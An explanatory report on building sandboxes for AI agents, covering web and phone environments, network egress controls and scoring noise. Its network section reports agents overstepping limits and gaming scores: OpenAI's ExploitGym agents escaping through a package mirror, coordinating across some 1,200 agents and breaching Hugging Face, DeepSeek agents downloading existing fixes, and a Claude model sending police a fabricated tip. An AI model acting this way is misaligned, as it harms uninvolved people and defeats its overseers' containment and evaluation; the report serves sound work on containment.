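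The original WebArena images are large. WebArena-Verified, a revised version, reduces the shop's image from 117 GB to 13.3 GB, according to ServiceNow's *Environments*. ServiceNow's *Environment Control* says each container also includes a control program that lets test software trigger a reset over the network, which helps on platforms that don't give users direct access to Docker.

Some newer copies replace the original software with a much simpler program. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) rebuilds the appearance of real websites and keeps each site's data in a small SQLite database, which it restores from a read-only original before every attempt. *WebHarbor* (2026), on which these copies build, requires the database to match the original byte for byte after a reset. This requirement makes resets easy to verify, but a rebuilt website may not do everything the real one does.

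### WebServ's copy-on-write disks

Training requires many copies of a website at once. Some systems let several agents share one website, but then the agents can interfere with one another. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own container and uses copy-on-write disks to reduce the resources each container needs.

WebServ copies only the changed blocks of a file, whereas Docker's usual storage copies the whole file. A shop's database file can be several gigabytes. Lu and colleagues measured the difference on WebArena's shop.

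| | Docker | WebServ |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 8.96 s | 1.78 s |
| Storage per environment | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory per environment | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

WebServ ran more than 200 environments on one machine, but it didn't reduce memory use because every environment still runs its own web server and database program. Each copy of the shop website uses 1.74 GiB, so the test machine's 1,024 GiB would be enough for fewer than 600 copies. The paper's claim that WebServ can run thousands of rollouts on one host looks too optimistic for this website.

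### CUA-Sandbox: one server with separate states

Several environments can share one running copy of the software, just as an online shop runs one set of programs for all its customers. OSWorld 2.0's websites work in a similar way, using a cookie to determine whose records to show. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to existing software, including WebArena and the desktop programs in OSWorld.

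CUA-Sandbox gives each environment its own version of everything that can change, while the environments share the programs and the original data. Giving each agent a different customer account would not be enough, because tasks may need the same account with the same order history, and some tasks change things that every customer sees, such as a product's price.

For each type of task, the developers list everything that can change and sort it into three groups:

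- **Lasting data**, such as databases and users' files. Each environment stores only its own changes to the shared original.
- **Data the software can rebuild**, such as caches and search indexes. Each environment has its own separate area for these.
- **Temporary resources**, such as screens and connections between programs. The system creates these again when it activates an environment.

Suppose agents A and B are using the same shop server. They have the same customer account and start with identical carts. When A adds a bottle of shampoo, the following happens:

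1. The system identifies the request as A's and notes the current version number of A's state.
2. It looks up A's entry in a table, which lists the database branch, login session and cache that belong to A.
3. The server saves the new item in A's database branch. Any background work that the request starts also uses A's entry.
4. When B opens the cart, the same server reads B's branch, which has no shampoo in it.

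The evaluator uses the same table, so it checks A's cart when it scores A. Yan, Jiao and colleagues use a similar pair of carts to illustrate the design, but they don't report the example as a test.

### Resetting one session while the other continues

Deleting A's changes immediately would be risky. If A's last click were still on its way through the server, the shampoo could end up in the new, supposedly empty cart. Casheekar and Tangirala's late changes to a shared service caused the same kind of error. CUA-Sandbox avoids it in four steps:

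1. It stops accepting new requests from A.
2. It waits for A's unfinished requests and background work.
3. It prepares a clean database branch, login session and cache while the old ones remain in place.
4. Once everything is ready, it switches A's whole table entry to the new version at once and accepts requests again.

The system rejects any delayed request that still carries the old version number. If the preparation fails, A's old state stays in place. The server keeps running throughout, and B can continue shopping.

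The researchers tested this procedure 100 times. It never mixed old and new state and never switched while a request was unfinished. When they switched without waiting, both errors occurred in all 100 trials.

Some software can't keep environments apart in this way. For example, a program may hold changing data in its own memory and have no way to tell which environment the data belongs to. In such cases, CUA-Sandbox gives each environment a private copy of the program. The system saves less memory as more programs need private copies.

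### Savings with eight environments

The paper's main claims are that throughput is up to 6.2 times that of Docker, memory use is up to 9.2 times lower and added storage is up to 504 times lower. All three figures come from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. The savings on the other benchmarks were mostly smaller.

| Docker → CUA-Sandbox | WebArena | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
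|---|---|---|---|
| Environments completed per second | 0.116 → 0.258 (2.2 times) | 0.179 → 1.109 (6.2 times) | 0.291 → 0.895 (3.1 times) |
| Memory per environment | 2,103 → 464 MiB (4.5 times less) | 1,745 → 190 MiB (9.2 times less) | 2,654 → 837 MiB (3.2 times less) |
| Added storage per environment | 6,757 → 13.1 MiB (516 times less) | 6,504 → 12.9 MiB (504 times less) | 62.7 → 29.1 MiB (2.2 times less) |

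The paper's appendix gives different results for VisualWebArena, with about 4.3 times the throughput, 1.7 times less memory and 390 times less storage. These results are labelled as coming from eight environments, but multiplying the throughput by the total time gives only two, so they may come from a smaller test. In further tests on VisualWebArena, throughput was 4.3 times as high as with Docker for four environments and 3.5 times as high for 16, so 6.2 times is the best case.

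The researchers express the expected memory saving as

$$(N-1)\,m_P + (N-Q)\,m_S - m_{\text{ctrl}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of environments and $Q$ is the number that can be active at once. One copy of the shared programs uses $m_P$ of memory, each active environment uses $m_S$ of private memory, and CUA-Sandbox's control software uses $m_{\text{ctrl}}$. With eight active environments, the second term is zero, so the saving is the memory used by seven copies of the shared programs, minus $m_{\text{ctrl}}$.

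Another experiment separated the effect of sharing programs from that of copy-on-write. With Docker, the website software for eight environments used 15,560 MiB of memory. Copy-on-write alone reduced this to 13,882 MiB, and sharing the programs reduced it to 3,261 MiB. The agents and browsers used about 7,000 MiB in every case, so sharing the programs cut total memory use by roughly half.

Most of the storage saving came from copy-on-write, which WebServ already used. The 504-fold figure also covers only the storage each environment adds. In the experiment on sharing, total writable storage fell from 53 GiB to 23 GiB.

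The speedup from CUA-Sandbox varied by site. It reset VisualWebArena's forum 7.3 times as fast as the conventional setup and WebArena's GitLab site 5.5 times as fast, but WebArena's shop only 1.03 times as fast.

### Did the agents behave the same way?

Yan, Jiao and colleagues ran four models with both systems to test whether sharing affects agents' success. They kept the prompts, step limits and evaluators the same.

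| Success rate, Docker → CUA-Sandbox | WebArena | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 21.89% → 22.43% | 28.34% → 29.06% | 67.29% → 70.62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.67% → 10.49% | 10.52% → 13.54% | 24.17% → 27.66% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.14% → 25.63% | 25.36% → 25.80% | 24.40% → 34.39% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 24.97% → 26.34% | 19.07% → 20.36% | 32.61% → 35.54% |

The researchers conclude that sharing preserves task performance. But Muse-Glimmer-30B's score on OSWorld rose by ten percentage points when only the system running the environments was supposed to change, and they don't explain the increase. More than half of it came from the "Professional" category, where the success rate rose from 24.49% to 53.06%, which matches a rise from 12 to 26 successes out of 49 tasks.

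Chance could account for part of the increase. The models ran at a setting that makes their choices vary between attempts, and the success counts are whole numbers, which suggests a single run with each system. But chance is unlikely to be the only cause. In the paper's 44 comparisons by website or task category, CUA-Sandbox scored higher in 36 and the same in eight. If the two systems were equivalent, random variation should have made CUA-Sandbox score lower in some.

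One possible cause is that the researchers counted unresolved environment errors as agent failures. If Docker environments crashed or timed out more often, CUA-Sandbox would score higher because it was more reliable. The paper doesn't report how many errors each system had. Some tasks may also have become easier because their starting state was different or because changes leaked in from another environment. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

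On OSWorld, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.5-9B were almost level with Docker, but Muse-Glimmer-30B was 6.7 points ahead with CUA-Sandbox. These results don't establish that Docker and CUA-Sandbox behave equally, and scores from the two shouldn't be compared directly.

The evidence for using CUA-Sandbox in training is better. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B once with CUA-Sandbox and once with Docker, then tested both versions the same way. The CUA-Sandbox version scored 13.05% on WebArena and 26.04% on OSWorld, compared with 12.93% and 25.48% for the Docker version. Both scored 27.03% on VisualWebArena.

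### The risk of an incomplete list

The main risk of CUA-Sandbox is that isolation depends on a complete list of everything that can change. When each environment has its own container, changes inside the website's software stay within that environment even if nobody anticipated them. CUA-Sandbox has a fallback for files missing from the list, but not for data that a shared program keeps only in memory.

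For example, a shop's server might keep the number of shampoo bottles in memory. If the developers overlooked this, A could buy the last bottle and B would find the product sold out, and B's failure would look like the agent's own mistake.

The published tests provide little evidence about such cases. The experiment on managing data outside the database used a task that only reads information, so it measured the extra time but did not test isolation. Yan, Jiao and colleagues say the system still needs testing with more varied changes and longer tasks.

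## What does a phone environment need?

A phone screen usually shows one app at a time. An agent has to tap, swipe and long-press, and it often needs more steps than on a desktop because less fits on the screen. Android interrupts with a permission prompt before an app can use the camera or read the contacts, and a notification can cover the button the agent was about to tap. Some tasks need hardware that a server doesn't have, such as a phone connection, Bluetooth or a camera. Many popular apps keep their data in an account on a company's servers, so restoring the phone doesn't reset it.

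Most phone environments run Android in an emulator, a virtual machine that simulates a phone. DeepSeek's full virtual machines for Android start from a prepared image or snapshot, according to Huang and colleagues.

### Starting and controlling an emulator

The operator sets up one emulator with the apps, contacts and files that the tasks need, then saves a snapshot that each attempt starts from. The benchmark *MAS-Bench* (2025) grants all necessary permissions and logs in to test accounts before saving the snapshot, so agents don't have to do either.

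The test software controls the emulator through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool for sending commands to an Android device. It can use adb to install apps, copy files, tap the screen and type text. When several emulators share a machine, each has its own adb port, which keeps their commands separate.

After the attempt, the test software can use the same connection to inspect the phone. Android normally prevents programs from reading another app's private data, so the inspection often requires administrator (root) access. Emulators can provide it, but ordinary phones usually don't.

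### How AndroidWorld sets up and checks a task

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) introduced 116 everyday tasks in 20 apps, such as taking notes, adding calendar events and recording expenses. The tasks run on an emulated Pixel 6 phone with Android 13. Before each task, the software sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so "tomorrow" always means the same date.

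Each task is a template with values to fill in. One asks the agent to send a particular text message to a particular number:

1. The software chooses the number and message at random. It uses a recorded seed, so it can generate the same values again.
2. It empties the phone's database of text messages.
3. The agent reads the instruction and uses the messaging app. It can see a screenshot and a text description of the elements on the screen.
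4. The evaluator reads the database through adb and looks for a message with the right number and text.
5. The software empties the database again.

Other evaluators look for a file, a calendar event or a changed setting. When the phone's stored data is hard to inspect, they check the screen instead. For example, when the task is to set a timer without starting it, the evaluator reads the time displayed.

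The random values let researchers test whether an agent can do a task in general or just got an easy version. In the original experiments, one agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds. It seemed unable to do some tasks with fixed values, but succeeded at them fairly often when the values varied.

AndroidWorld's apps need no login and can store their data on the phone. They are either part of Android or fixed versions of open-source apps, so a company can't change them without warning. This makes tasks much easier to repeat, but it excludes most shopping and workplace chat apps. Using these apps doesn't necessarily make the tasks easier. Rawles and colleagues note that open-source apps often have less polished interfaces, which can make them harder to use.

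Even with these apps, the reset is incomplete. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that AndroidWorld's general reset command mainly returns the phone to its home screen. AndroidWorld restores an app by copying back its saved files. Unlike a snapshot of the whole emulator, this doesn't restore anything the app was holding in memory.

The best agent in the original paper completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. By 9 November 2026, the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each based on a single run. Favreau, Lo and colleagues tested their own system three times with new random values in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026). It averaged a 98.0% success rate and completed 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs. AndroidWorld can therefore still measure how consistent the best agents are, but it has little room left to measure improvement.

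### Adding apps that need accounts

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 201 harder tasks, also in 20 apps. About 62% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. The researchers host open-source alternatives to apps that need accounts: Mattermost in place of Slack, Mastodon in place of X, and the shopping app Mall4Uni. The emulator and the apps' servers run together in a Docker container.

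Each task starts from a snapshot of the phone, and the researchers can also set the starting data on the servers. To score an attempt, the evaluator reads a server's database in 47.3% of the tasks and the phone's storage in 36.8%. In the rest, it compares a written answer with the correct one or uses records that modified apps save during the attempt.

Forty of MobileWorld's tasks also use external tools, such as GitHub, maps and stock data, whose information can change outside the researchers' control. But *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, points out that MobileWorld doesn't vary the tasks' values or starting states, so repeated runs can't show whether an agent depends on particular details.

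The best score on MobileWorld was 51.7% at its release in December 2025. By July 2026, a model from Alibaba had reached 82.1%, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Alibaba researchers also led the development of MobileWorld, and the model trained in an environment based on the benchmark's own apps, so its score may be a poor guide to how well it would use unfamiliar apps.

Other recent environments add more apps. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) extends AndroidWorld to 27 open-source apps and uses a language model to judge results that a script can't easily check. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) runs 62 apps in its emulators, including commercial ones such as eBay and Booking.com. Commercial apps are more realistic but harder to reset.

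### Running hundreds of emulators

Rawles and colleagues say AndroidWorld needs 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space. Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 GB of memory, because they also counted the emulator program and the software that controls it. The complete Docker image took up 20 GB of disk space. Several emulators can share most of that space, but each needs about 1 GB of its own.

The emulator took a median of 78 seconds to start, and setting up the apps could extend the wait to minutes. Wu and colleagues ran this test without KVM, the Linux feature that lets virtual machines use the processor's built-in support for virtualization. Emulators usually start faster with KVM.

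Alibaba used emulators to train an earlier phone agent, described in the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025). Ten servers ran up to 512 emulators at once. According to Wu and colleagues, the servers had 3,840 GB of memory in total, or 7.5 GB per emulator, including memory for the apps' servers. After each rollout, the system reset the environment and reused it for another. If a container failed, one from a standby pool replaced it.

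For Qwen-UI-Agent, Alibaba replaced emulators with redroid, which runs Android in a container on the host's kernel. Emulators were difficult to scale because they depended on KVM, which many rented servers don't offer. Redroid can run on ordinary container servers, but its isolation is weaker. Alibaba reports up to 10,000 environments in parallel, including desktops, browsers and search environments, but doesn't say how many were phones.

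Emulators on rented servers can also lack features. Those used by Favreau and colleagues had no phone connection, Bluetooth, root access or adjustable clock. To read the apps' private data without root, the researchers re-signed the apps with their own key and installed a helper app signed with the same key. Even so, only 87 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks ran on the cloud emulators in the final test. Another 13 ran on AndroidWorld's standard emulator, mostly because they involved text messages, the camera or accessibility hints, and 16 ran on physical Pixel 7 phones because they needed an adjustable clock or real Bluetooth.

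Some failures are not the agent's fault. Favreau and colleagues reran attempts that failed because an emulator crashed or a service was unavailable, but not those in which the agent itself failed. They also examined 105 failures by a simpler agent and attributed six to the environment or the evaluator.

### Physical phones

Alibaba also trains and tests agents on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. These agents encounter changing layouts, unexpected pop-ups, permission requests and unreliable networks, which an emulator with fixed apps leaves out. When an app shows a CAPTCHA, the agent can hand control to a person and continue afterwards.

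The phones need constant supervision. A scheduler tracks the condition of every phone, app, account and network connection. If one fails, the scheduler moves the task elsewhere and stops using the faulty one until a person has checked it. A separate model reviews each attempt to decide whether the agent or the environment caused any failure.

Alibaba runs more tasks on each phone by giving it several virtual screens, each with a different app and agent. The agents still share an operating system, so one could presumably affect another by changing a setting for the whole phone.

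Scoring is also less reliable because researchers usually can't read a commercial app's database. A model often judges the screenshots instead. When Wu and colleagues checked 118 of these judgements by hand, they found 12 errors. A second model also made 12 errors, some of them on different attempts.

Renting devices can be expensive. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with small apps inside WeChat, in which cloud devices cost $0.17 a minute. A training pass of 12,000 attempts cost about $28,000, or $2.33 per attempt. The model that judged the results accounted for only half a cent per attempt.

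### A simulated phone in a browser

MobileGym imitates Android and 28 apps in a web browser, so it needs neither an emulator nor a phone. Each simulated phone uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in about three seconds. In one test, 256 of them ran on a single server with about 100 GB of memory and completed the whole benchmark in six minutes.

The simulator stores everything that an agent can change as structured text, so it can restore or copy the state exactly. It can also compare the phone before and after an attempt to find changes that the task didn't require, such as an extra message. Nine agents made such changes in 4.7 to 14.5% of their attempts.

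The simulated apps have only the main features of the real ones, and their developers must program any pop-ups or network delays. To find out whether training in the simulator helps on a real phone, Wu and colleagues tested a small model before and after training. On 59 tasks, its success rate rose from 32.2% to 72.9% on a Redmi phone and from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator.

One task on a real phone was to publish a post in a Reddit community that required a topic label, a rule the model hadn't encountered in training. The original model kept tapping the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model added the missing label and published the post.

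The results show that skills learned in the simulator can transfer to a real phone, but they don't establish how well the simulator predicts performance in general. The researchers chose mainly tasks that the model could sometimes do in the simulator, used only one phone and ran each task once before and once after training. They also left out eight tasks that would have changed an account permanently or needed a starting state they couldn't recreate on the phone.

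| Environment | Fidelity | Cost | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android emulator | Real Android and apps, but some hardware features may be missing | About 4.5–7.5 GB of memory per phone in published setups | A snapshot restores the phone, but not outside accounts |
| Android container on a server | Real Android and apps, sharing the host's kernel | Can run on ordinary container servers | Prepared starting states for the phone and self-hosted apps |
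| Physical phone | Highest, with real hardware and live apps | Devices, accounts and regular maintenance | Often partly manual, and some changes are permanent |
| Simulated phone in a browser | Imitates the screens and main features | About 400 MB of memory per phone | Exact, from stored data |

For large-scale training, emulators or containers with self-hosted apps seem the best compromise. A smaller set of tests on physical phones can then check whether the agent works with live apps.

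### Limited evidence, especially for iPhones

Few studies compare the same agent on the same tasks in an emulator and on a phone. Favreau and colleagues used both, but ran each task in only one of them, so differences in the scores may reflect different tasks. There is also little independent evidence on how often phone evaluators make mistakes. Dong, Ma and colleagues' audit of failed attempts didn't include any phone benchmarks.

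There is much less evidence on iPhones. The start-up times and memory figures above all come from Android or an imitation of it. Favreau and colleagues' software can control both simulated and physical iPhones, but they have published tests only on Android. They also list a company's results page for a benchmark called iOSWorld. None of this shows how quickly an iPhone environment can start, how completely it can reset, or how many can run at once.

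## What should an environment be able to reach on the network?

In the date-repair task, the agent might install a package, read the Python documentation or look up an error message. All of these need egress, network traffic that leaves the environment. But the agent could use the same connection to send out a password or change something on a stranger's website. It could also find the answer online. If the library's developers have since released a version that handles 29 February correctly, an agent that can install Python packages can download it and copy the fix.

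DeepSeek's agents have tried similar shortcuts. Huang and colleagues report that the agents installed newer package releases to look for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write, and scanned the network for reachable package servers. Copied code also passes the hidden tests, so the score alone doesn't show where a solution came from.

### From no network to full access

Operators can cut an environment off completely, connect it to the whole internet, or choose something in between.

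| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside the environment | The task is impossible if the image lacks something it needs |
| Local package mirror | Packages on a server that the operator runs | Many environments share the server, which may have internet access itself |
| Allowlist | Addresses that the operator has approved | The filter doesn't check what the agent sends to them |
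| Proxy outside the environment | Approved sites, through a program that can inspect and change each request | Somebody has to write good rules, and the proxy must withstand attack |
| Full access | The whole internet | Mistakes can affect real people and organisations |

The date repair needs no network, because the image already contains the library and its packages. Other tasks may need a website without their developers realizing it. In May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get internet access through the company's package server.

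A local mirror lets agents install packages without contacting public websites. If it holds only releases from before the 29 February bug was fixed, it also keeps agents from downloading the fix. But every environment then depends on the mirror. If it goes down, agents fail tasks they could have solved, and the model learns from the wrong scores. DeepSeek therefore runs several copies of each mirror behind a single address. When one copy fails, the network redirects its traffic to the others within seconds.

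DeepSeek combines mirrors with an allowlist for each task, so the Sphinx example could permit Python packages but not JavaScript ones. A small filter program for each environment checks outgoing traffic against the permitted addresses, ports and protocols and rejects anything that doesn't match. The training software can change the rules between stages of a task, for instance by allowing downloads during installation and blocking them before the agent starts its repair.

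This kind of filter doesn't inspect the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload to the same address. If the list includes a site where anyone can post files, an agent can use that site to send data out.

A proxy can be more selective because it receives each request and decides whether to pass it on. Microsoft's cloud service for agent environments runs one by default. Customers can list permitted hosts, add rules that block requests, and send a record of the proxy's decisions to their own monitoring systems, according to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*. They can also connect environments to a private company network, which avoids exposing internal services to the public internet but lets agents reach them.

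The prototypes that Willison released in November 2026 start with no network access. A user who needs it can turn on a proxy, choose the permitted hosts and read a log of the requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give agents full internet access in its cybersecurity tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default. The nine runs don't show how often an ordinary agent would do this, because the task involved hacking and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

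### Using a credential without seeing it

An agent may need to use a private service, such as a company's code repository. The simplest way to give it access is to put an access key in a file or an environment variable, which is a named value that programs can read. The agent can then read the key, and might print it in a log or send it to the wrong website.

A proxy can add the key instead. In an example from Cloudflare, this works as follows:

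1. The developer stores the key outside the environment and writes a rule that links it to one host.
2. The agent sends that host an ordinary request, without a key.
3. The proxy recognises the host, copies the request and adds the key as a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request.
4. The proxy sends the new request to the service and returns the reply to the agent.

The agent never needs to hold the key, and requests to any other host go out without it. But the agent can still do whatever the key permits, so the key's permissions matter as much as its secrecy. For example, if the key allows its holder to delete the repository, the proxy will add the key to the agent's deletion request too.

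Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that changes requests usually has to decrypt them first. The programs in the environment then have to trust the proxy's certificate, and some reject it.

Products may offer this method alongside the older one. Microsoft lets customers add credentials at the proxy, which keeps them outside the environment. It also lets customers supply secrets as environment variables at start-up, but the agent's programs can then access those secrets directly.

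### OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in containers with no direct internet access. Agents got their packages from an internal mirror running Artifactory. Other research jobs could also read web pages through a cache with central rules. OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited sites, and make network activity traceable to a particular model.

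The mirror had access that the containers lacked, and from 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

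Strengthening each container would not have closed this route. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its connection to the internet, and the agent got out through the mirror instead.

The mirror also connected agents that should have been isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found with help from Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents used the mirror to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, separate environments did not isolate agents that shared a service.

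Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model at OpenAI had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages came from this group. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the test, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Either way, a faulty task gave them a reason to test the network boundary.

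METR's account is the more independent of the two, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI missed some early signs of the problem and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

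| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Agents continued to use the mirror this way in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The mirror had failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that agents had administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
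| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | By the next day, staff had connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the flaws staff had found, but agents got back on the internet on 8 July through a different one. According to OpenAI, incident leaders didn't yet recognise how significant the messages between agents were. Staff recognised the connection to Hugging Face when they found its credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

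On 20 July, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every job in the affected research environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing traffic from those jobs. It later removed the mirror from the environment. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI's new rules also prohibit high-risk environments from reaching the internet through another service, except for a cached web service when a task needs it. One set of network controls surrounds each environment, and a second, independent set surrounds the whole group of machines. Neither an agent nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

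OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It estimates, with hindsight, that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert would only have helped if staff had acted on it, which they didn't do on 27 June.

In preliminary tests after the incident, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and harness used in OpenAI's public products. Tests of maximum hacking ability deliberately omit these safeguards, so they depend more on the network boundary than ordinary use does.

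### Anthropic's report of October 2026

OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the company's intentions. Most of the later cases at Anthropic involved ordinary use of real websites, so the limits lay largely in what the model was told to do. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company describes four types of behaviour:

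- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around the limits of the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. That gap mattered on 18 July, when the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in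 the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and they found it in the website's records. The model had sent it almost twelve weeks before Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay.

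Anthropic believes the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The false tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because nothing was in the model's way. The model chose a harmful task that its instructions had failed to exclude.

An allowlist would have made this test impossible because the pages were random. A proxy that blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip regardless of the model's judgement, but it would also have blocked many harmless forms.

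Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains its models. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

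The incidents at both companies have drawn official attention. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

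### What a test loses without the live internet

Anthropic's suspension makes its evaluations less realistic. People send browser agents to websites that no developer has prepared, with unfamiliar forms, unclear rules and access restrictions. A self-hosted shop or a recorded page contains only what somebody chose to include, and a developer who hadn't anticipated false police tips probably wouldn't build a police tip form. Without tests on live websites, some bad behaviour may first appear when customers use the model.

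On the other hand, the police and the families of murder victims never agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic also took weeks to find an action that it could have prevented only by catching it within seconds. While detection is that slow, the suspension seems justified, especially because it is meant to be temporary and many tests can continue on copies of websites.

ClawBench offers a partial alternative by blocking only the final request on a live website. But a person has to identify that request beforehand, which nobody can do when the model invents its own tasks on random pages.

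OpenAI's rule is less sweeping than Anthropic's. Lower-risk research jobs may still fetch live pages through its controlled web service, but only after case-by-case approval. This keeps some realism but depends on the company judging the risk correctly, which its staff failed to do in June when they let ExploitGym continue.

For many cybersecurity tests, the loss is smaller. In AISI's test, the target was inside a simulated network, so an agent without internet access would mainly have lost public documentation and tools. A real attacker would have those, so the score might understate what the model can do. Operators can replace part of what is lost by including documentation and tools in the image.

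Turning off internet access requires checking that it is really off. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth because it left out some tests that also had internet access.

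Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a classifier that checks during tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also looked for configuration errors in its recent internal tests and found several that models had used, but none that had led to a break-in outside the environment.

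## How much can the environment change a test result?

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, partly by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct for a fault in the environment that affects every run the same way.

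### Four causes of a wrong score

The environment may fail to start correctly. For some images in *TerminalWorld*, the harness couldn't install third-party agents, so those agents never attempted the task. Harbor's own agent needs no installation and started normally. Counting the failed installations as wrong answers would have favoured Harbor's agent.

The environment may also have too little memory or time. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can pass under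 the same limit.

Conditions outside the sandbox sometimes change. On the live-web benchmark AssistantBench, an agent asked to find a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

Finally, the evaluator may misjudge the final state. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a database task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instructions.

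A faulty build can cause grading errors. In a different Terminal-Bench task, the build left the evaluator without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

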